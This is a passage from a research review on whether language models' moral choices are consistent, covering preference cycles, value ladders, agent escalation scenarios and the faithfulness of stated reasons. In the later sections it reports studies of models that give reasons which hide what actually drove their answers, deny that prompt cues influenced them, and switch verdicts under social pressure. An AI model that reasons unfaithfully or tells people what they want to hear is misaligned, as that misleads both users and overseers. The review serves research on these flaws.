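Few of these outcomes involve a conflict between moral principles. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested such conflicts in *Do large language models rank moral values?* by showing five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asking which was morally worse. Each description violated one of seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. They gave each model all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 60 complete sets of choices.

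In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), the choices fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs. In just 8 of these, the model also gave the higher-ranked wrong a probability of at least 90% in every pair, and 6 of those 8 came from GPT-5.2.

A 60% success rate and a cycle rate below 1% are closer than they look, because each set contains 35 triples and a single cycle is enough to fail it. If each of the 24 failed sets had just one cycle, only 1.1% of all triples would be cyclic. The true rate is probably higher, since a set can contain several cycles. Still, random choices would produce a consistent ranking in only about 0.24% of sets, so the models' choices clearly have some structure.

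That structure depends heavily on which wrong comes first. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or whether a ranking existed at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of the sets for Grok, xAI's model, physical harm ranked as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

Averaging can hide this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all severity levels and both orders, four of the five models had a clean ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking in any individual set.

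Pooling a model's choices across both orders of presentation can hide a cycle. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time, whatever the order, but chooses x over z 40% of the time in one order and 80% in the other. The first order has a cycle, but the average for x over z is 60%, so the pooled choices look transitive. Mazeika and colleagues also pooled both orders, which is a sensible way to remove position bias but may have hidden some cycles that a user who sees only one order would encounter.

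### One ranking or several

Cycles can come from combining consistent rankings, not just from random errors. If three voters rank three candidates as xyz, yzx and zxy, each voter is consistent, but a majority prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model does something similar, drawing each answer from one of several consistent rankings.

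Researchers tested seven open models for strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually chooses x over y and y over z, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Nearly all the models broke this condition more than chance would predict. In dilemmas from the Moral Machine, GPT-OSS-20B sacrificed a male athlete to save a male executive, and the executive to save an old woman, but the old woman to save the athlete.

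This last example is a real cycle, but choices can break the condition without forming one. The condition is guaranteed to hold only if every option's utility is equally noisy, and Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome's utility have its own variance. Suppose x, y and z have mean utilities of 1.2, 1 and 0, and variances of 2, 0.25 and 0.25. The model then chooses x over y 55% of the time, y over z 92% of the time, and x over z only 79% of the time. These choices break the condition even though they all come from a single utility function.

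Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predicted the models' choices better than one. But this was also true of factual questions. Predicting OLMo 3 7B's choices took the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings for the populations of US cities and 2.4 for the Moral Machine. Cities have only one correct order by population, so the extra rankings there can't reflect multiple values.

Wasson and colleagues also tested whether choices could come from a mixture of rankings, and found that only 13 of their 60 sets of choices could. Their test used exact probabilities with no margin for error, so it would have rejected sets that nearly fit, and the two studies tested different models. But the results still support opposite conclusions, so it is too early to say that models switch between several consistent sets of values.

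### Value ladders

All of these studies test whether choices among a fixed list of options are consistent. Ajayi and colleagues argue that this test is too easy to pass, because some utility function will nearly always fit a fixed set of choices. They instead changed the options, making one reason stronger or weaker and keeping the rest the same.

Each "value ladder" starts with an outcome from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three less attractive versions of the outcome and three more attractive ones, making seven tiers. One ladder has "A human is happy for ten minutes" in the middle. At the bottom, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and at the top, they feel happiness more intense than any they have felt before.

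GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders in three ways. It had to choose the better tier in at least 95% of pairs, put all seven tiers in the intended order, and judge whether each step changed only the intended property. The researchers kept the 100 ladders that no check ruled out. The last check was lenient, because it let through 115 ladders with inconclusive results and only 9 that clearly passed. So for most of the ladders, the study has no firm evidence that each step changes only one reason.

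The researchers tested 16 configurations of various models, some with reasoning mode on and some with it off. When the models compared two tiers of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. This figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only ladders that GPT-5.5 could put in order.

The harder test compared every tier with 30 fixed alternatives from elsewhere in the list. Each comparison ran 20 times, ten in each order. This gives a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and alternative. A curve is strictly monotonic if the rate never falls from one tier to the next. With 100 ladders and 30 alternatives, each model has 3,000 curves.

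On average, only 59.5% of curves were strictly monotonic, with configurations ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. In their slides, Ajayi and colleagues show Z.AI's GLM-4.5 Hybrid choosing between the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. The model's chance of choosing happiness fell at two points as the happiness became more intense, including at the top of the ladder.

Scores also did not rise consistently with model size. With reasoning mode off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%. Reasoning mode raised the score for five of the six models tested with and without it.

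Results also varied by subject. With reasoning mode off, the average was 68% for ladders about life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are least coherent where people disagree most, because the training data contain the same disagreements. The evidence for this is thin, since life and species has only four ladders, personal freedom has three and religion has one. If the religion ladder was badly written, that could explain the whole result for that subject. US politics is also contentious, but it has 29 ladders and was not among the weakest subjects.

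### What strict monotonicity leaves out

The 40.5% failure rate exaggerates how often the models went wrong, because each curve has six steps and a single fall in the win rate is enough to fail it. If falls were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that the win rate fell at about 8% of steps.

Many of these falls may be tiny. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a failure with a curve that rises from 0.10 to 0.90 but dips from 0.50 to 0.48 partway, a difference of less than half an answer in 20 runs. If a model's true rate were 50% on one tier and 55% on the next, 20 independent runs on each would show a fall about 32% of the time. The researchers used a temperature of zero, which should reduce such noise. The paper also defines a count of statistically significant falls, which would help to distinguish real falls from noise, but its tables don't include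 the results.

A cycle requires the win rate to cross 50% in the wrong direction, so a fall in the rate is not necessarily a cycle either. If a model chooses one tier over the alligator 95% of the time and the next tier 90% of the time, it still prefers both to the alligator. The share of failed curves therefore can't be compared with Mazeika and colleagues' cycle rate, and the two studies conflict less than their conclusions appear to.

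Strict monotonicity has the opposite weakness with flat curves. A model that always chooses the ladder over the alternative, or never does, passes because its win rate never falls. Such choices can be coherent, since a sensible judge should always choose an alternative that is far better than anything on the ladder. But a flat curve gives no evidence that the model responds to the strength of the reason.

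The researchers therefore also used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether the win rate tends to rise across the tiers, even if it falls slightly between some tiers. The table shows the results for the nine models tested with reasoning mode off.

| Model | Strictly monotonic curves | Curves with a significant upward trend |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 63.5% |
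| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | 87.4% |

The two measures rank the models very differently, with a correlation of about −0.54 across all 16 configurations. Opus 4.6 with reasoning mode on had the most monotonic curves (80.1%) and the fewest with an upward trend (58.0%). At least 22% of its curves must therefore have been monotonic without a significant trend, which means they were flat or nearly so. GLM-4.5 Base came last on monotonicity but second on upward trend. The researchers scored it using its token probabilities, which almost never tie, so its curves may have failed the monotonicity test because of very small dips.

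At a temperature of zero, ten runs of an identical prompt produce nearly identical answers. The trend test counts each run as separate evidence, so it will find significant trends too easily. Its percentages are probably too high, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

A fall also need not be a contradiction, because some options are hard to compare. A person may be unable to say whether a career in law would be better for her than one in music, and a slightly higher salary in law would not settle it, though she would prefer the higher salary to the lower one. If she had to choose between law and music at each salary, her choices might go back and forth. Her preferences are incomplete, so she has no settled ranking of the two careers for those choices to contradict. The same could be true of a model that easily ranks seven degrees of happiness but has no stable way to weigh any of them against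 an alligator, though it would still be a poor guide to that choice.

### Raising the stakes for an agent

To test monotonicity and stability under paraphrase when a model has to act, Libert and colleagues wrote three scenarios in which it works as an agent that can use software tools. In the privacy scenario, a customer asks a financial firm's assistant about its data policy. In another, an agent detects a leak at a chemical plant but has instructions to wait for legal review. In the third, a support agent has to decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down because of the cost.

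Each scenario escalates through five levels. The leak grows from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. The price of the upgrade rises from a small fee to half the customer's monthly pension. In the privacy scenario, the data range from a name and email address to financial and medical records. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of every level and ran each of the 25 versions 100 times on nine models.

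They also wrote versions with an added fact that makes one option better for everyone involved. In the chemical scenario, for example, a manager gives permission to intervene. The added fact favors acting in half of these versions and not acting in the rest.

The scores use the rate at which a model takes the action, written p. For each level j, p̄ⱼ is the average rate over the five paraphrases, and sⱼ² is the variance of the five rates. Stability is

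S = 1 − √( average over levels of (sⱼ² − noiseⱼ) / 0.30 )

The noise term, p̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ)/100, is the variance expected from chance alone with 100 runs. A negative difference counts as zero. The largest possible variance of five rates is 0.30, so S ranges from 0 to 1.

Monotonicity compares how far the average rate ends up from where it started with how far it moved in total:

M = N / (T − E)

N is the difference between the rates at levels 1 and 5, T is the sum of the absolute changes from each level to the next, and E is the amount of back-and-forth movement expected from chance. If the back-and-forth movement is no larger than expected from chance, M is 1. If the rates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, then N is 0.5, T is 0.9 and E is about 0.07, so M is about 0.60.

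Decisiveness is low when the average rate is close to 50%:

D = 1 − 4 × average over levels of p̄ⱼ(1 − p̄ⱼ)

Pareto viability uses the versions in which one option is better for everyone. If c is the share of runs in which the model chooses that option, then

P = 2c − 1

The overall score is the fourth root of S × M × D × P, with a negative P counted as zero. A model that scores zero on any of the four therefore scores zero overall.

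Pareto viability deals with the flat curves that were a problem for the ladders. A model that takes the same action in every run gets full marks for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness, but it is right in only half of the versions with an added fact, so P and the overall score are both zero.

M measures only whether the rate keeps moving in the same direction, not whether that direction makes sense. A model that became more likely to sell the upgrade as its price took up more of the customer's pension would score 1. The value ladders are stricter because they specify which way the win rate should move.

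### How the nine models did

The overall scores, averaged over the three scenarios, ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. The last column of the table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between two paraphrases at the same level of escalation.

| Model | Chemical leak | Privacy | Upgrade | Average | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
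| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9 on monotonicity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4, one of the exceptions, recommended the upgrade less often as the price rose to the fourth level, then more often at the fifth. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found that judgments mostly shifted in one direction. Adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships made nearly all the models it tested more willing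 to break a moral rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Paraphrasing had much larger effects. At one level of one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases, and eight of the nine models had at least one gap of more than 50 points. The researchers also reworded the insider-trading scenario one feature at a time. Llama 3.3 never broke the rules with some company names but broke them in 88.7% of runs with another.

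A gap of 99 points between paraphrases indicates less inconsistency if it occurs near the level where a model's judgment switches. If a model starts to intervene at level 3 under three paraphrases and at level 4 under the other two, the gap is 100 points at level 3 and zero at every other level. S would be about 0.55, which summarizes the model's consistency better than the largest gap does.

The paraphrases also need to be equivalent. The researchers say they kept every morally relevant feature and number the same, but they report no independent check. They rewrote long scenarios in full, which leaves more room for an accidental change in meaning than rewording the short questions used in most other studies.

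### When one fault lowers two scores

Libert and colleagues describe stability, monotonicity and decisiveness as orthogonal, meaning that each measures something separate. But they compute decisiveness from the average over paraphrases, so an unstable model can also look indecisive.

Suppose that, at every level of escalation, a model never takes the action under two paraphrases and always takes it under the other three. The five rates are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.6 and their variance is 0.30, the maximum. Subtracting the noise of 0.0024 leaves 0.2976, so S is 1 − √0.992, or about 0.004. This low score is fair because the wording completely determines what the model does.

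Decisiveness is 1 − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.04, although the model makes the same choice in every run of a given paraphrase. A model that took the action in 60% of runs under every paraphrase would also score 0.04, and that score would correctly reflect its indecision. The two models score the same because p̄(1 − p̄) adds the average of p(1 − p) within each paraphrase to the variance of p between paraphrases. Only the first term measures indecision. In the example it is zero, so the whole 0.24 comes from differences in wording.

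The unstable model therefore loses points twice, and its overall score is 0.11 even with full marks for monotonicity and Pareto viability. Calculating decisiveness for each paraphrase separately and then averaging would raise D to 1 and the overall score to 0.25. With a milder fault, where the rates are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the same change would raise the overall score from 0.51 to 0.66.

On the privacy scenario, six of the nine models scored below 0.20 for decisiveness. Libert and colleagues take this to mean that the same prompt leads to opposite actions about half the time. But some of these models may instead act predictably on each paraphrase and differently across paraphrases, and the average scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

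Monotonicity has a similar weakness, because it also uses the averages. If, as the leak gets worse, a model becomes more willing to intervene under one paraphrase and less willing under another, the two trends can cancel out, leaving a flat average and an M of 1. The high monotonicity scores show that the averages rarely reversed, but not that the model behaved sensibly under each wording.

Libert and colleagues present their scores as a demonstration of the method, not a ranking of models, and three scenarios are too few for a ranking. Kimi K2.6 came first overall without the best score in any scenario, because it avoided the very low scores that most of the other models got on privacy. Each scenario has a scripted history leading to a single choice, so the results may not apply to agents that gather information and make many decisions on their own. The researchers ran the models at a temperature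 of 0.7, and a lower setting would probably have made them look more decisive. Developers have since replaced several of the nine models with newer ones, and nobody has yet repeated the test on those.

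## Whether stated reasons match the choices made

A model's verdicts can be consistent with one another without matching the reasons it gives for them. It might endorse honesty as a principle, recommend lying to a dying patient, and explain that advice with a reason that did not affect it. Researchers need a separate test for each of three faults of this kind.

| Fault | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
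| The reasons conflict with the choice | A model writes that patients have a right to the truth, then recommends the lie | Score the reasons and the choice separately and compare them |
| The reasons fit the choice but did not cause it | A model recommends the truth because of the patient's rights, but would have recommended the lie if that option had come first | Change the prompt, and see whether the choice changes and whether the reasons mention why |
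| The reasons change whenever the verdict does | A model appeals to kindness when it answers "yes" and to the patient's remaining decisions when it answers "no" | Push the model towards the other verdict and compare the reasons |

### Endorsed principles and particular choices

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives when asked general questions, and its revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions about concrete cases.

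In an early test, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 two questionnaires from moral psychology. In the first, the models rated how much general considerations such as fairness and loyalty matter to right and wrong. In the second, they rated how bad 68 specific wrongs were, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers. The researchers ran each model 200 times and checked whether its general ratings predicted its specific ones. The general ratings accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the specific ratings for most kinds of wrong, and about 10% at best, compared with 17 to 38% for people. The researchers concluded that both models were hypocrites.

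But the comparison with people is misleading, because people differ in their values, while repeated runs of one model differ mostly by chance. Someone who cares unusually strongly about fairness will tend to judge cheating unusually harshly. A model with perfectly stable values would show no such relationship, because its general ratings would never vary. Claude came close to this when the general questionnaire came first, as its answer to each of the 30 questions was the same in every valid run. The low figures could therefore mean either that a model's judgments don't match its stated values or that its stated values hardly vary.

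A better test compares a model's ranking of values with its choices. *Virtue Semantics* (2025) reported such a test on Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4. The researchers measured in several ways how much weight each model gave to different virtues, then gave it simple dilemmas in which virtues conflicted. Even the most consistent model's ranking predicted its choices only imperfectly. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) used a more direct method, naming the values behind each option to see whether the model changed its choice. Larger versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2 usually kept their choices more often than smaller ones.

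The size of the gap between a model's stated values and its choices also depends on whether the model can decline to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values twice for each of 24 models, first by asking the model which of two values mattered more and then by having it decide 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model had to pick a side every time. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. When models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many gave them constantly, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

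Part of the gap therefore comes from forcing models to choose. If a model has no settled preference between privacy and truthfulness but must name one, the researcher will record a principle the model never really endorsed. However, every model gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the abstract comparisons, so the higher correlations cover at most about half of them.

### Values in written advice

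People who ask a model for advice usually get free text, not a choice between two options. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) compared stated values with the values in free-text advice. They used 4,941 requests for advice and ten basic human values, including security, achievement and tradition. For each request, GPT-4o first labelled every value as one the advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally, then wrote a reply in a separate prompt. Two other GPT models then identified which values the reply encouraged or discouraged.

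The researchers coded the labels as 1, −1 and 0. To calculate the alignment distance, they added up the differences between the two lists and divided by 20, the largest possible total, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is a complete reversal. Their alignment rate is the average F1 score for the three labels, with a maximum of 1.

GPT-4o had an alignment rate of 0.45 and a distance of 0.17. On a sample of 500 requests, four models had rates between 0.44 and 0.48, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. When the models wrote out their reasoning before replying, the rate fell slightly for three of the four, and GPT-4o's distance rose to 0.18. Rakshit and colleagues concluded that models' advice often doesn't reflect their stated values.

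These scores count any value the reply doesn't mention as neutral, so a reply can score badly without contradicting the model's stated values. Suppose a model labels six values "encourage" and four "neutral", and its reply promotes three of the six and mentions no others. The distance is 3/20, or 0.15. F1 is 0.67 for "encourage" and 0.73 for "neutral". If "discourage", which applies to none of the values in either the labels or the reply, has an F1 of zero, the alignment rate is 0.46. This distance and alignment rate are close to GPT-4o's, but the reply contradicts none of the model's stated values. GPT-4o's replies probably contained some real conflicts, but the scores don't show how many.

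Errors in labelling the replies would also lower the scores. Agreement between the judge models and human annotators was about 0.62, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between two people was about 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 on the full labels.

When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before replying, achievement, power and stimulation often appeared only in the reasoning, while security was more likely to carry over into the reply. This isn't necessarily a fault, since an adviser may consider someone's ambition, decide that their safety matters more, and then talk only about safety.

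### Kohlberg's stages and "moral ventriloquism"

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* compares reasons and choices more directly, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages. At stages 1 and 2, people reason about punishment and their own interests. At stages 3 and 4, they appeal to other people's expectations and to rules. At stages 5 and 6, they appeal to abstract principles such as universal rights.

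The researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas. In one, a doctor must decide whether to tell a patient the truth, and in Kohlberg's own, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The researchers asked the models to answer directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and in the role of a moral philosopher. A judge model then assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 answers.

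| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Stages 5 and 6 account for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. The models' true share may be about 98%, because a chart in the paper's appendix shows stage 4 answers from only two models, at about 11% each, and nearly all other answers at stages 5 and 6.

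The researchers also rated the choices and compared them with the reasons. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for unrelated categories to 1 for a perfect association, was 0.61, so reasons and choices were fairly closely linked for most models. But some models regularly gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices rated at stage 3 or 4, a mismatch the researchers call "moral decoupling". The gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

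The researchers' proposed explanation is "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned the language of mature moral reasoning from their training without the development that leads people to it. They say that testing this hypothesis would require looking inside the models.

Cramér's V measures whether reasons predict choices, not whether the two are at the same stage. If every stage 5 reason came with a stage 3 choice and every stage 6 reason with a stage 4 choice, V would be 1 even though no reason matched its choice. So the value of 0.61 doesn't show that most reasons and choices were at the same stage.

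### Whether a choice has a stage

Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, so a choice by itself probably can't have a stage. Three doctors might all tell a patient the truth, one for fear of being caught in a lie (stage 1), another because the hospital requires honesty (stage 4), and the third because everyone has a right to make decisions about their own life (stage 5 or 6).

Charts in the appendix label choices only as rule-breaking or rule-following, with rule-breaking as the principled choice expected at stages 5 and 6. In the doctor dilemma, nearly all the answers followed the rule, which is presumably to tell the truth. If the researchers rated choices this way throughout, an answer that recommended honesty out of respect for the patient's rights would count as a high-stage reason paired with a lower-stage choice, even though the reason supports the choice. This may explain some of the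 decoupling between reasons and choices.

The same charts show that the models chose to break the rule in nearly all their answers to the trolley, stolen food and broken promise dilemmas. The agreement of more than 0.90 across dilemmas, which the researchers describe as "near-robotic", measures only the stages of the reasons. The models used similar elevated language in each dilemma but did not always make the same choice.

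The stages assigned to the reasons are also uncertain. The researchers compared three judge models, whose average ratings were all between 5.35 and 5.47, but the judges may still have assigned different stages to the same answer. All three had training that rewards talk of rights and universal principles, so they may have overrated answers that sounded this way. The study has no human ratings to check the judges' ratings against.

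Psychologists also dispute whether the later stages are better. Carol Gilligan, for example, argued that Kohlberg's scale undervalues reasoning about care and relationships. An answer about sparing the patient pain might therefore score lower than one about her rights, even if it is no less mature.

Other researchers have avoided the problem by choosing dilemmas in which each option clearly goes with one value. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) does this, starting from 200 everyday dilemmas with descriptions by experts. In one, someone must choose between refilling the filter they share with their housemates and getting to work on time. If an answer recommends refilling the filter but argues for punctuality, the mismatch is obvious, and nobody has to decide which option is more mature.

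In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), models could agree with human annotators about whether something was wrong but give different reasons. The models appealed to keeping promises much less often than people did, and to harm, respect and justice more often.

Readers don't reliably notice bad reasons. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model's moral reasoning depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they found an error in the reasoning. They also missed omissions more often than contradictions, which matters because an explanation can be sensible throughout and still leave out what determined the choice.

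### Whether the reasons caused the choice

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that it is often unfaithful. In one test, they gave models example questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

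In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues found a similar problem in newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They put hints in the prompts and looked at cases where the hints affected the answers. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a review of this research, the models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

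How often a model acknowledges using a hint depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Researchers also test faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the part they cut or changed.

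In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) made models choose which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They then added a cue, usually a single sentence, such as a claim that people in a survey preferred saving the young. Cues shifted the choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers only repeated the question. About 18% of the statistically significant shifts went against the cue.

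The researchers then asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78% of the cases where a cue had backfired, in this task or in a test of social stereotypes, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice. Most of these denials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek had few backfires, and in 92% of them it said that the cue had affected its choice.

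But many of the denials could be true. Suppose a cue in favor of the young reduces the share of answers that save them from 50% to 35%, so the share that save the old rises from 50% to 65%. If the cue changed answers in only one direction, 50 of every 65 answers that save the old would have been the same without it, and a model that denied its effect after saving the old would be right 77% of the time. The experiment shows that the cue affected the choices overall, but not which individual choices it changed.

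Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested stated reasons by removing them. Four small or medium-sized models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, the attributes included efficacy and safety. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most.

The researchers used a model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. To find the main influence on a new choice, they multiplied each weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8, and one drug is one level better than the other on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety 1.6, so safety is the main influence, although efficacy has the larger weight.

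This method correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the estimated main influence only 61% of the time. Many mismatches involved near-ties between attributes. In a related comparison, the named attribute and the estimated main influence differed in 42% of cases when the top two attributes contributed almost equally, but in only 11% when one contributed clearly more.

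For 314 of the mismatches, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute from the prompt and asked again. Removing the estimated main influence changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. Some of these changes are noise. Across all the models, two choices differed about 27% of the time when the researchers only repeated a problem or reordered its parts, so the named attribute may often have had little effect. The choices weren't arbitrary, though. When the researchers replaced a drug attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the label's border thickness, the models almost never named it.

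### Reasons that follow the verdict

A model can also produce a reason after the fact. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to choose secretly from a list of ten options. The models had not chosen anything, since their later answers were spread across the list. But once a model named an option, it produced a reason that supported that option. The models could also report an existing reason, and did so when the researchers had put both a choice and a reason in the prompt beforehand.

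Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied what happens to models' stated reasons when pressure changes their answers. They told nine models that experts or most people favored a certain answer, without giving any argument for it. They examined 500 cases in which a model had reasoned step by step and abandoned the benchmark's answer for the suggested one. On moral questions, the reasoning supported the suggested answer in 81.6% of cases. In another 16%, the reasoning supported the benchmark's answer, but the model still gave the suggested one. On factual questions, the shares were 62.8% and 34.8%.

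Before they were pressured, the models agreed with the benchmark's answers to the moral questions only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. Even GPT-4o agreed only 48.6% of the time, which suggests that something was wrong with the questions or their labels. It is therefore hard to say that the models moved from right answers to wrong ones. But the reasoning usually changed along with the verdict, and that finding doesn't depend on the labels being correct.

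A model's stated reasons may not support its verdict when the facts contradict that verdict. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested a model that can fill in missing text in any order, so the researchers could set its verdict on a factual claim and have it write the justification afterwards. When they set the wrong verdict, the justification still supported the right one in 44% of cases. On the question about the dying patient, the justification would probably match the verdict more often, because there are good reasons on both sides.

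A model can give different reasons in different cases and still be consistent. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) tested models on more than 600 trolley problems, in which saving some people means letting others die. Advanced models appealed more to duties when the two sides were balanced and more to consequences when they were not. This pattern could come from a single coherent view, since the number of lives can't settle a choice between two equal groups.

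The facts about the dying patient are the same in both versions of the question. If her remaining decisions and goodbyes are a good reason to tell her the truth, they are still a reason when the model recommends the lie. The model could have acknowledged them in its first answer and explained why kindness matters more, but it didn't mention them.

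## How training produces fluent answers that disagree

Standard training rewards a language model for giving a good answer to each prompt, and only indirectly for giving answers that agree with one another. A model can therefore learn to argue well for the comforting lie under one wording of the question about the dying patient and for the truth under another. It is less clear why a particular wording favors a particular answer. Researchers have pointed to conflicting values in the training text, the model's tendency to side with the user, fine-tuning, and role-play, with better evidence for some than for others.

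### What each stage of training rewards

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three standard training stages: pretraining on large amounts of text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training on comparisons between answers.

During pretraining, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. (The loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity.)

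Suppose that 80% of the training texts that use one wording of the patient's question go on to defend the lie, compared with 30% of those that use a second wording. If the model gives the lie a probability of q after the first wording, its average loss on that choice is

−(0.8 ln q + 0.2 ln(1 − q))

The average loss is lowest when q is 0.8 after the first wording and 0.3 after the second. If the two wordings are equally common, a model that uses these probabilities has an average loss of 0.56. A model that ignored the wording and set q to 0.55 for both would have a loss of 0.69. A model that was nearly certain of one verdict would do much worse, because the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. The best predictor therefore gives answers that depend on the wording.

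Pretraining encourages some consistency. The same parameters process two wordings of a question, so a model that learns to treat them as equivalent can use what it learned from one to predict what follows the other. But this helps most when the texts that follow the two wordings agree, as they usually do on simple facts.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of loss to example answers. If the people or models that wrote the examples disagreed about comforting lies, the model learns from both sides.

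In preference training, people or a judge model compare two answers to the same prompt. Developers often train a reward model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Another method, direct preference optimization, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods usually treat each prompt separately. Suppose an answer favoring the lie scores 5 and one favoring the truth scores 4 under the first wording, and the scores are reversed under the second. Opposite verdicts then earn a total of 10, while giving the same verdict twice earns 9. Developers could add a reward for agreement, but the standard method doesn't include one.

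After training, the model usually has no record of other conversations to keep it consistent either.

### A system with two stances

A system that had learned these probabilities perfectly would have two stances, each a verdict with reasons that fit it, and would express both fluently. It would take stance A, in favor of the lie, with a probability of 0.8 in response to the first wording and 0.3 in response to the second. Otherwise it would take stance B, in favor of the truth.

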